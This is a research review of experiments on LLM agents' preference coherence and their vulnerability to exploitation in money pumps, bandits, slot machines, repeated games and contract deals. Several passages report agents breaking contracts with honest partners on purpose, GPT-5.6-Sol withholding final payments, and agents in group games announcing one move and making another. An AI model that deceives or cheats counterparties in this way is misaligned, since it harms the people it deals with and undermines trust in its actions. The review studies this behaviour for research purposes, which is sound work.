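Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as models get larger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute this with a stricter test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the last, and had models compare every statement with 30 fixed alternatives, repeating each comparison 20 times. As the statements in a ladder improve, a model should never become less likely to choose them over a given alternative.

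*Incoherent Values?*, a web presentation by MINT, the laboratory behind the study, describes one test in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between giving a human some level of happiness and saving one alligator from death. The happiness ranged from a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to feeling happier than ever before, while the alternative was always the same alligator. The model became less likely to choose the human's happiness when it rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose to the highest level.

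Across sixteen model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves had no such dip. The models still identified the better of two rungs from the same ladder 97.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves without dips, at 80.1%.

However, a dip does not always create a money pump, because the model's usual choices form a cycle only if the dip crosses 50%. If a model chooses mild happiness over the alligator 95% of the time and ordinary happiness over the alligator 90% of the time, its curve fails the test, but the model still usually prefers either kind of happiness to the alligator. The failure rate therefore overstates how many curves a counterparty could exploit. Most curves were also close to a steady rise or fall, with an average fit of 0.93 out of 1. But Ajayi and colleagues report that models often chose one option nearly every time, so some dips could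 be complete switches from one option to the other.

Models appear much more coherent in a simpler setting. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. Even though the models had to answer with a single token, they were at or near perfect on transitivity, which rules out preference cycles. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third option that was worse in every respect, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Buchanan and Foster conclude that this changes the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent.

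These findings are compatible, because ranking investments by two numbers is much easier than weighing a person's happiness against an alligator's life. A model that is consistent on 95% of questions may still lose money if a counterparty can find the other 5% and trade on them.

Reasoning usually helps, but by very different amounts. The table gives the share of curves without dips in Ajayi and colleagues' test:

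| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less coherent, and GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both settings. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on questions about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on questions about religion.

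Tak and colleagues are more positive about reasoning. They tested four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that models that reason before answering satisfied them more often across model families. However, in their tests of two axioms, they told the model to maximise its monetary gain. With that instruction, a model can find the right answer by calculating, and reasoning makes calculation easier. A question about religion offers nothing to calculate, which may be why reasoning helped GPT-5.4 so little there. Arithmetic also cannot settle which gamble to prefer when their average payoffs are nearly equal.

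A model that reasons can still be sensitive to other text in its context. When Tak and colleagues told a Qwen model to act as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure payment. Such emotional prompts also made the model slightly less likely to satisfy the axioms. These prompts were direct instructions, and a counterparty's attempts to frighten an agent might have less effect.

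### From conflicting answers to repeated losses

Andrews and Sarkar's baseline test, the gamble experiment and Ford and colleagues' study used separate sessions for their questions. They show that a counterparty could make money if a model traded at its stated prices, but they don't show that an agent would keep accepting the same losing trades within an episode. After one round of the P and D trade, the context would contain the agent's choice, its two prices and a $2 loss. The agent might notice the conflict and correct one of its answers, which would be consistent with Goldstein's argument about the agent of a single context. Or it might treat the trades it has accepted as a pattern to continue.

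No published experiment appears to have settled whether language models notice and resist exploitation by running a money pump on one through repeated trades in a single context. The nearest candidate is a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), it showed that models' inconsistent probabilities and cyclic preferences are exploitable by constructing Dutch books and money pumps against them. But a researcher can construct these from answers given in separate sessions, and Andrews does not describe any repeated trading within a conversation.

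Economists have carried out such trades with people, imposing losses on subjects whose prices contradicted their choices. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) applied arbitrage to preference reversals, and *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) reported that reversals became less common in simpler and more market-like conditions. Telling people about the contradiction has less effect, and most keep both their choice and their prices when given a chance to change either.

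A person who wants to stop losing can lower the price of D, choose D over P, or refuse to trade. An agent would have the same options, so an experiment should record which it uses.

The human studies also suggest that people answer differently when a gamble has consequences. Early experiments with real money found little change in the overall rate of reversals, but Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined existing data in *Preference Reversals* and found that choices and prices agreed more closely if the payment scheme rewarded truthful answers. According to *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, playing the gambles changes people's answers even without payment, perhaps because the outcomes let them "keep score". The models in the gamble experiment had no score to keep, so an agent that can see its bank balance might be more consistent than the 30.7% figure suggests, although nobody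 has shown that models respond to a score as people do.

A direct test could use the same models and gamble pairs in four conditions:

- **Separate sessions.** The model makes its choice and states its two prices in three different contexts, as in the existing experiment.
- **One session without trades.** The model answers all three questions in one context, in an order that varies between runs. This shows whether seeing its own answers is enough to make it consistent.
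- **One session with trades.** A counterparty offers the P and D trades up to ten times. The agent sees its balance after each round and can change its prices, choose differently or refuse.
- **One session with random losses.** The agent makes the same kinds of decisions but loses similar amounts through fees that do not depend on its answers. This shows whether it responds to the counterparty's scheme or to losing money in general.

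If the second condition eliminates the reversals, the counterparty cannot run a money pump within a single context. If reversals remain, the third condition measures how long the agent keeps paying for them. At $2 a round, an agent that never adapts loses $20, while one that refuses after the third round loses $6. The counterparty should then offer a new pair of gambles with different numbers. An agent that had only lowered its price for D might start losing again, while one that had recognised how the trades exploited it would refuse the new ones too. The gambles should also differ from those in the published human studies, since a model might refuse the trades because it recognises a famous experiment rather than because it learned from its losses.

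## Experiments on learning from rewards and losses in context

An agent with inconsistent preferences can still escape a money pump if it uses its record of past losses. Several experiments test this ability without an opponent by showing a model its past actions and their results.

### Returning scores to the context

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models only their own earlier answers and a number for each. The procedure repeats four steps:

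1. The model receives a task and writes an answer.
2. A program, or a separate call to a model, scores the answer.
3. The software stores the answer with its score, which it labels "Reward".
4. The model receives the same task again, together with as many stored attempts as its context window can hold.

Each prompt also contains an instruction, which in one version alternates between asking for an answer unlike all the earlier ones and asking for the best answer the model can give based on the highest-scoring earlier ones. In another version, the model chooses which of the two to do.

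One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. GPT-4.1 attempted 100 problems up to 50 times each and was never told whether an answer was correct. A separate call to GPT-4.1 rated each step from 0 to 3 by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. By the end, the model had solved 90% of the problems at least once. Drawing answers independently and keeping the best one solved 49%, even though that method used the true results to choose. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods based on verbal self-criticism, solved 47% and 44%. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini eventually outperformed the other methods by about 20%.

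Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every score to zero, and when they kept only the last three attempts. The models also did much worse when asked for a different answer each time without seeing any scores. The researchers conclude that the models learn from the scores and do not simply benefit from trying many things.

Kwon and colleagues dispute that models improve in context by learning from rewards. Across four benchmarks and six models, they flipped the scores so that bad attempts looked good, randomised them, or removed them. The improvement curve hardly changed, even when the prompt told the model to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones. If a purchasing agent worked this way, swapping the results on its good and bad invoices would make little difference to its next order.

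Flipping the scores is a more informative control than setting them all to zero. All-zero scores also indicate that every attempt failed, which could hurt the model's performance even if it never compares one score with another. But the two studies used different tasks and prompts, so models may use scores in some settings and ignore them in others.

The Game of 24 also has no penalty for wrong answers, and one correct answer is enough. By contrast, an agent that found a fair supplier on its fiftieth order would already have paid for 49 bad ones.

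### Choosing among suppliers of unknown quality

Suppose an agent orders from one of five wholesalers each week, and every delivery is either fine or spoiled. One wholesaler's deliveries are fine 60% of the time and the others' 40% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is best. It sees only the result of the order it placed. This is a multi-armed bandit problem. The agent has to balance exploring (ordering from wholesalers it knows little about) against exploiting what it has learned so far.

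An agent that explores too little can get stuck with a worse wholesaler. Suppose it tries each wholesaler once and from then on orders from whichever has the best average. The best wholesaler's first delivery has a 40% chance of being spoiled, which would give it an average of zero. If any other wholesaler's first delivery was fine, that wholesaler's average always stays above zero, so the agent never goes back to the best one. This happens in about 35% of runs, since 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35.

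Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a problem with these odds. They call a run a suffix failure if the agent never chooses the best option again after some point. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs of 500 rounds. In some other set-ups, the agent instead chose all the options about equally often and never settled on the best one. The only set-up that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an average result for each option calculated by software, and an instruction to reason before answering. Without the calculated averages, the same set-up failed. GPT-4 could therefore act on a summary of its results but not on the raw list, and an agent with a pile of invoices has only a raw list.

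Newer models do better, but the wording of the problem can still mislead them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. The prompt included the average result for each option. Scores ran from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the options were named with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 and Qwen3-32B 0.15–0.16, about the same as UCB1, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, at 0.29–0.47.

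Austin and colleagues then gave the options misleading names. In a farming version, the worst field was called "Productive Grassland" and the best "Arid Desert", and OLMo scored 0.97, almost the worst possible result. Gemini was unaffected by the field names but scored 0.56 on a clothing task with misleading descriptions. Warning the models that names might mislead usually helped in these cases, but by very different amounts. A supplier could exploit this weakness because it chooses its own name and describes its own products.

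Models were also much more likely to try another option after a negative number than after a positive one, even when the options differed by the same amounts. This could help an overcharging supplier. If the agent buys cans at $1.50 and sells them for $2, it still makes 50 cents on each, so it may not look for a cheaper supplier.

To leave a bad supplier, an agent also has to work out which supplier is bad. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated this step from gathering evidence. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The model pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the one it thought was biased. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose which buttons to press almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, the button it named had an average probability of 52% of being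 the biased one, given the evidence. With extended reasoning, the average was 80%.

Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from drawing poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from gathering poor evidence by only 3.0 points. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to test. A purchasing agent with the same weakness might correctly judge the invoices it has but fail to request the quote it needs to reach a decision.

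### When a reliable option stops working

In a standard bandit problem, the quality of each option never changes. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested an agent on a task where it could. The agent handled scheduling requests over 90 turns with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at any time. At certain turns, the working group could change without notice. After a change, calls to the old group returned only a failure message, which stayed in the agent's context.

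Ye's accuracy score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group of tools after each change, so a perfect agent scores 1. In a second condition, the prompt included instructions to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, with the switching rule | Turns without a call to a newly working group, normal prompt | The same, with the switching rule |
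|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's low score under the normal prompt is misleading, because the model still completed most of its tasks. It usually found the working group but kept calling the failed ones. Calls were free in this test, but a buyer that behaved the same way would get its drinks while still paying suppliers that had stopped delivering.

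GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise failures and act on them when given the switching rule, but did not do so consistently by default. The two weaker models hardly improved even with the rule. Describing the tools differently also changed behaviour. GPT-5.5 called all five groups of cloud storage tools on every turn when Ye presented them as parts of one service, but only about one group per turn when Ye presented them as rival providers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also narrowed its choice, but to a group that didn't work.

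### Losing and betting again

In the experiments so far, the agent always had a better option to find, but in a casino the best option is to leave. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 and a slot machine that paid three times the bet with a probability of 30%. A $10 bet returned $9 on average, a loss of 10%. In each round, the model could bet or stop and keep its balance. The prompt listed every earlier bet, its result and the balance afterwards, and could also include the number of consecutive losses.

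Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and the model chose the bet, from $5 to $100, in the other half. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, under 32 combinations of prompt instructions.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Bet again after first loss, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 68.8% |
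| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 98.0% |

Bet size explains part of the difference, because going bankrupt takes at least ten losses at $10 a bet but only one at $100. To control for this, Lee and colleagues tested three of the models with a fixed bet equal to the highest bet the model could choose. The models still went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum bet.

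A further experiment with Llama suggests why. When the program set every bet at $70, Llama bet again after a first loss 18% of the time and went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it chose one bet of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it, it bet $37 on average, bet again after a first loss 45% of the time, and went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could choose a new bet of up to $70 each round, it bet only $31 on average, but it always bet again after a first loss and went bankrupt in 85% of games. Being able to change its bet after a loss therefore mattered much more than being able to bet less. Similarly, a purchasing agent that can adjust its order after each bad delivery may keep buying from a supplier it should leave.

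When models chose their own bets, they also raised the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58% after a single loss. For a model that started with a $10 bet and lost it, this would mean betting about $14 of its remaining $90. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10%, only because the balance shrank. The 58% probably overstates the effect, because Lee and colleagues counted every decrease as zero, so a model that varied its bets at random would also appear to raise them. The share also rose after a win, by 28%.

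Some models wrote that they were trying to win their money back. GPT-4o-mini, down to $70 in a related investment game, cited "the need to recover from the previous loss" and aimed for $100. The loss was in its context, but the model used it as a reason to continue. Five of the six models used language about recovering losses more often after a loss when they could choose their bets. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Lee and colleagues counted keywords, which can also appear in warnings against chasing losses. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to bet more to recover its losses, but only to warn that doing so could use up its funds.

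Instructions strongly affected how often the models went bankrupt. In the investment game, asking the models to set their own target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%, and the models often raised the target as they played. In a separate slot-machine test, where the models could choose bets of up to $70, Lee and colleagues told them that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. The bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to 0% for Gemma, but only from 82% to 47% for Llama. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may well stop sooner.

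### Beliefs that don't follow the evidence, and bets that don't follow the beliefs

A model that keeps betting might not understand its odds, or might understand them and bet anyway. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for both problems.

To test how models update their beliefs, they showed each model some of a patient's measurements and obtained its probability that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a new probability. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the new probability should have been:

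p₂* = P(E | D) p₁ / [P(E | D) p₁ + P(E | not D)(1 − p₁)]

Here p₁ is the first probability, D is diabetes, and E is the new evidence. The model's new probability typically differed from p₂* by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and by about 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis less accurately after receiving the new evidence.

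The models had to give their diagnoses as a single character, without reasoning first. Guiomar and colleagues found that reasoning greatly improved the conclusions that models drew from evidence, which suggests it would have helped here. Some of the gap may also come from bad estimates of how likely the measurements were, which is hard even for a doctor to judge.

To test whether models act on their beliefs, Pal and colleagues asked them for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market odds imply 50%, and against it if they imply 90%. Each model's bets matched its stated beliefs at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin toss, so they generally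 understood the task.

A model that sees the market odds might reasonably move its estimate part of the way from 70% towards 50%, but it would still favour the same side. This would explain smaller bets, but not bets in the wrong direction. However, the prompt also described the market as fair. A model that took this to mean the odds were correct would have no reason to prefer either side, even though the prompt told it to follow its own beliefs.

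Later work is more favourable to the models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of the beliefs that guide a model's actions, especially in highly capable models. If so, asking a current agent how likely its supplier is to be cheating should give some indication of what it will do next. Pal and colleagues' results are still a reason to check its orders too.

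### Losses without an opponent

The slot machine paid out 30% of the time whatever the model did, and Ye's tools stopped working on a schedule. A supplier, by contrast, can respond to the agent, and might raise its price once the agent has settled into a routine, then offer a discount when the agent starts asking for other quotes. Ye's switching rule would be little use against a supplier that overcharges but always delivers, because no order ever fails.

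These environments also don't include anyone who argues with the model. Pal and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of argument when they told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A sensible model should defend the answers it is most confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model always stands by confident answers at least as often as doubtful ones, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama was more likely to change its answer when it had been more confident. The challenge was a single scripted remark, whereas a supplier could blame its prices on an aluminium shortage and answer each objection.

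A real opponent might also make an agent more careful. A model that keeps playing a slot machine could be quicker to stop dealing with a person who has broken a promise, so these experiments may overstate or understate how easily a counterparty could exploit it.

These experiments also gave no one a reason to hide losses. The slot-machine prompt labelled each losing round "LOSS", and Song and colleagues attached a score to each answer. The drinks supplier, however, has an incentive not to mention that others charge less, and its invoice shows only its own price.

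## Repeated games and contracts against partners who defect

To study partners that can respond to an agent, researchers often use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, see the result, and play again. In the version below, each cell gives the agent's points first and the partner's second:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
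| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, defecting always earns a player one more point than cooperating. Suppose the partner defects every time. Over five rounds (C for cooperate, D for defect), four simple strategies give these results:

| Agent's strategy | Agent's moves | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 0 | 20 |
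| Tit-for-tat | C D D D D | 4 | 8 |
| Permanent retaliation | C D D D D | 4 | 8 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 5 | 5 |

The first agent is being exploited because it gives up a point in every round while the partner collects four. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, loses only the first round, before it has any evidence about the partner. Permanent retaliation cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects in every later round. It differs from tit-for-tat only if the partner goes back to cooperating, because tit-for-tat then cooperates again.

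An agent that always defects scores highest against a defector, even if it notices nothing about its partner. A good score is therefore weak evidence of learning.

Language models retaliated in early experiments too. In 2023, Akata and co-authors had GPT-4 play short repeated games. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. GPT-4 therefore changed its strategy within an episode, but it treated a partner that defected once by mistake like one that intended to cheat.

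### A caterer that delivers nothing

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues turned the same choice into a business deal. A customer and a caterer have an eleven-week written contract. In the six odd-numbered weeks, the customer decides how much to pay, which can be nothing. In the five even-numbered weeks, the caterer decides how many ingredients to buy and how many dishes to make. The two cannot talk, renegotiate or get refunds, but each sees what the other paid or delivered.

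The researchers prepared 180 contracts and had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol play both roles, telling them to maximise their own profit or benefit. Their partners were programs with strategies similar to those above. One always honours the contract. Another honours it until the agent breaks it, then stops for good. The third, the exploiter, never pays or delivers anything.

One of the contracts scheduled payments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. Leaving aside its clauses for forgiving a missed delivery, a customer loses $62 if it stops after the exploiter's first missed delivery, $130 if it waits for a second, and all $180 if it never stops.

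Two measures describe how an agent reacts. Reciprocation is the share of games in which the agent broke the contract at least once after its partner broke it first. Exploited compliance is the average share of its remaining obligations that the agent still met. Both leave out games in which the agent owed nothing more after the breach, which was the case for about a quarter of the customer's games. The table shows how customers with $200 fared against the exploiter:

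| Customer | Reciprocation | Exploited compliance | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 22.2% | $127.90 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.2% | 0.8% | $145.80 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 0% | $143.30 |
| Program that stops after a breach | 100% | 0% | $143.70 |
| Program that always pays | 0% | 100% | $54.60 |

Even the program that stops after a breach lost $56.30 on average, because a customer has to pay before finding out that nothing will arrive. Claude lost about $16 more. Claude's exploited compliance falls to 15.5% if every remaining payment counts equally, so it was more likely to keep paying when few payments remained.

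The results for caterers overstate how well the models resisted exploitation. All three models reciprocated in 100% of games against a customer that never paid, but so did the program that always tries to honour its contract. That program started with only $20 or $40 for ingredients, so it presumably ran out of money and could not deliver. Its exploited compliance was 11.9%, compared with 9.9% for Claude.

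Money lost is a better measure here. The program that always tries to deliver lost $28.40, Claude lost $19.60, Gemini lost $11.40 and GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing. The customer had missed a payment before the caterer bought its first ingredient, so the caterer could have avoided the whole loss. Claude may have been betting that a delivery would persuade the customer to pay late, but in these games the customer never did.

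### Learning from a breach, or readiness to breach

The same agents often cheated partners that had done nothing wrong. Against the program that cooperates until its partner breaks the contract, they broke it first in this share of games:

| Model | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.6-Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the food. Another model classified each agent's first breach from its reasoning and actions. It labelled 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the caterers'. It attributed most of the caterers' other breaches to poor planning.

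The results only partly support the idea that these agents resist exploitation simply because they are quick to break contracts. In the customer role, the model most willing to cheat an honest caterer was also the one that never paid a dishonest caterer after a breach. But in the caterer role, Claude cheated honest customers most often and also lost the most to the exploiter.

The timing of the breaches is also evidence against it. GPT-5.6-Sol made 83.1% of the payments it owed to cooperative caterers, or about five in six, as one would expect if it withheld only the last of six payments. Against the exploiter, it made 99.7% of the payments due before the first breach and none afterwards. The missed delivery clearly changed its behavior, so this is in-context adaptation.

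The agents had little to work out, however, because every test contract stated that a breach by one party entitled the other to stop performing immediately and permanently. A customer that received no food only had to apply a clause already in its context. The exploiter also did not try to hide its aim, unlike some adversaries in negotiation experiments. A caterer that delivered five dishes out of six would be harder to judge, because in most of the simulated environments honest caterers also lose stock to spoilage and incomplete shipments, and the customer cannot see their inventory.

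When the researchers told agents not to break contracts without cause, or warned them that a breach could lose them future business, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But they tried these prompts only with cooperative partners. Trying them with the exploiter could help separate the two explanations. If agents still stopped paying the exploiter, a general readiness to cheat could not explain their resistance.

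### Groups whose members break their announcements

Shi and colleagues studied agents that could go back on an announced move, rather than on a written contract as the exploiting caterer does. They put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. After seeing what everyone had announced, done and earned, it gave each of the others a trust score from 1 (will definitely lie or defect) to 5 (reliably follows through), with a short note.

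The largest steady losses came in the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the diner who orders it, while a cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive always gains $3.80 more, because the others pay four-fifths of the extra cost.

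A single Llama agent did badly among four agents of another kind. These are the results when it announced its order first:

| | Llama among four GPT agents | Llama among four Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's average gain per round | $0.82 | $0.02 |
| Average gain of each of the others | $2.37 | $2.62 |
| How often the others broke their announcements | 79% | 14% |
| Llama's trust in them, early to late rounds | 1.21 to 1.77 | 2.08 to 3.27 |
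| Rounds in which Llama ordered the cheap dish | about 31% | about 52% |

The last row is calculated from the gains, assuming that the other four always ordered the expensive dish. That assumption also reproduces their own average gains. Llama could have earned $2 a round by doing the same. The gap opened in the first round and lasted through the tenth. Speaking last, after hearing all the other announcements, lowered Llama's average gain to $0.23 among GPT agents and to a loss of $0.10 among Claude agents.

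Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. This explanation fits the GPT group better than the Claude group. The Claude agents rarely broke their announcements, so if they nearly always ordered the expensive dish, they must usually have said that they would. In that case, Llama's growing trust in them was accurate, since the score measures only whether agents keep their word. Yet Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time.

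Results from groups made up entirely of Llama agents suggest a simpler explanation, that Llama favours the cheap dish whatever anyone announces. Those agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one almost every time, and each gained $2.99 per round. Their average trust in one another was 1.07, close to the minimum, although they were cooperating almost perfectly. Llama ordered the cheap dish less often among GPT and Claude agents, so its partners had some influence on it, but not enough to prevent the losses.

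In the GPT group, Llama's low trust scores are evidence that it noticed it was being exploited. It rated its partners as probable liars but still ordered the cheap dish in about three rounds out of ten. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because the prompt for planning the next round included the agent's latest notes and scores but no running record of its earnings. An agent could therefore remember that its partners had lied but not how much it had lost as a result.

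Claude changed its words more than its behaviour. In all-Claude groups, agents broke 100% of their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish and gained about $2 each throughout. The false announcements in the first round cannot have been retaliation, because nobody had done anything yet. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, also covers promises that models break for their own benefit without provocation.

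### An opponent that learns to exploit a learner

Llama lost because it adapted too little, but adapting can also be a weakness, as the theorems on exploiting learners imply. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this by training one language model to exploit the way another one learns. They call the first model the shaper. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and each answered with a single letter. They played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs at the start of this section. Training repeated these steps:

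1. The two play a game of 20 rounds. The learner sees the rules and both players' moves in the previous round. The shaper also sees a running count of how often each combination of moves has occurred.
2. After the game, an algorithm adjusts the learner's weights to make the moves that earned it more points more likely.
3. They play four more games, and the learner's weights change after each one. The shaper's weights stay fixed, but its count carries over.
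4. After the fifth game, the algorithm adjusts the shaper's weights to increase its total score over all five.

The shaper therefore benefits from moves that lose points now if they change the learner in a way that earns the shaper more points later. An ordinary learner has no such incentive, because its training covers only one game at a time.

| | First player, points per round | Second player, points per round |
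|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper against a learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The learner came close to the worst possible result, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. The shaper sharply reduced its own cooperation early in training, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a count of past moves within each game, without training it over a whole series. Both players then ended up at 1.00, so extra information alone does not explain the shaper's success.

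This is a different kind of learning from the drinks buyer's. The learner adapted through changes to its weights between games, and within a game it remembered only one round, so it could not have noticed nineteen losses in a row. A model with the whole game in its context could notice, and might stop cooperating. But such a model also responds to its record in some regular pattern, which an opponent could in principle learn to exploit. The experiment doesn't rule out either possibility.

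Being open to influence can benefit the learner. When the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 without changing the learner's rewards, the shaper led the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return. The learner then earned 2.86 points a round, nearly three times what two ordinary learners had earned.

### Memorised strategies and retaliation by default

A model has probably read about the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat many times in training. If it recognises the game, it can follow a well-known strategy from the first round, and it may retaliate more because it is following that strategy than in response to its losses. Renaming the moves is one way to check for this. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that changing the letters for the two moves could shift Gemma's initial chance of cooperating from about 25% to about 75%, before any training. This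 does not prove that Gemma had memorised a strategy, but it shows that a model's first moves can depend heavily on wording unrelated to the payoffs.

Sajja and colleagues rewrote one of their catering environments as a hotel-cleaning deal and as an AI-hosting deal, with the same rules and proportionally larger sums. Averaged over both roles and all three partners, Claude broke the contract without provocation in 32.0% of catering games, 43.8% of hotel-cleaning games and 56.7% of AI-hosting games. Reciprocation stayed between 96.8% and 100% for every model in every version. Changing the story therefore affected retaliation less than it affected unprovoked cheating. However, the caterer-type roles inflate the reciprocation rate, and all three versions kept the clause that permits stopping after a breach.

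An agent can retaliate without recognizing that it is being exploited, as Das and Dube's results with a random partner showed, and unfamiliar wording cannot solve this other problem. For example, a customer could stop paying after any missed delivery without asking why the food had not come.

An experimenter could test whether an agent recognises exploitation by giving it two caterers with identical delivery records. One keeps the money, while the other can prove that a flood destroyed its kitchen. The agent might sensibly stop paying both, since neither is delivering. After the kitchen reopens, the agent would choose one of them for a new contract. If it consistently picks the flooded caterer, regardless of which caterer it dealt with first, it has distinguished cheating from bad luck. If it refuses both or picks at random, it may have stopped paying earlier only because the food didn't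 arrive.

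## Negotiation experiments on recognising a hostile party and acting on it

A hostile party is harder to recognise in a negotiation than in games with open defection, where an agent can see at once that something is wrong. A party that rejects every offer may be sabotaging the talks, or it may simply have high standards, and an agent has to work out which from the party's arguments and votes. An agent that recognises a hostile party still has to find a response that helps.

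### Twenty negotiations with a hidden saboteur

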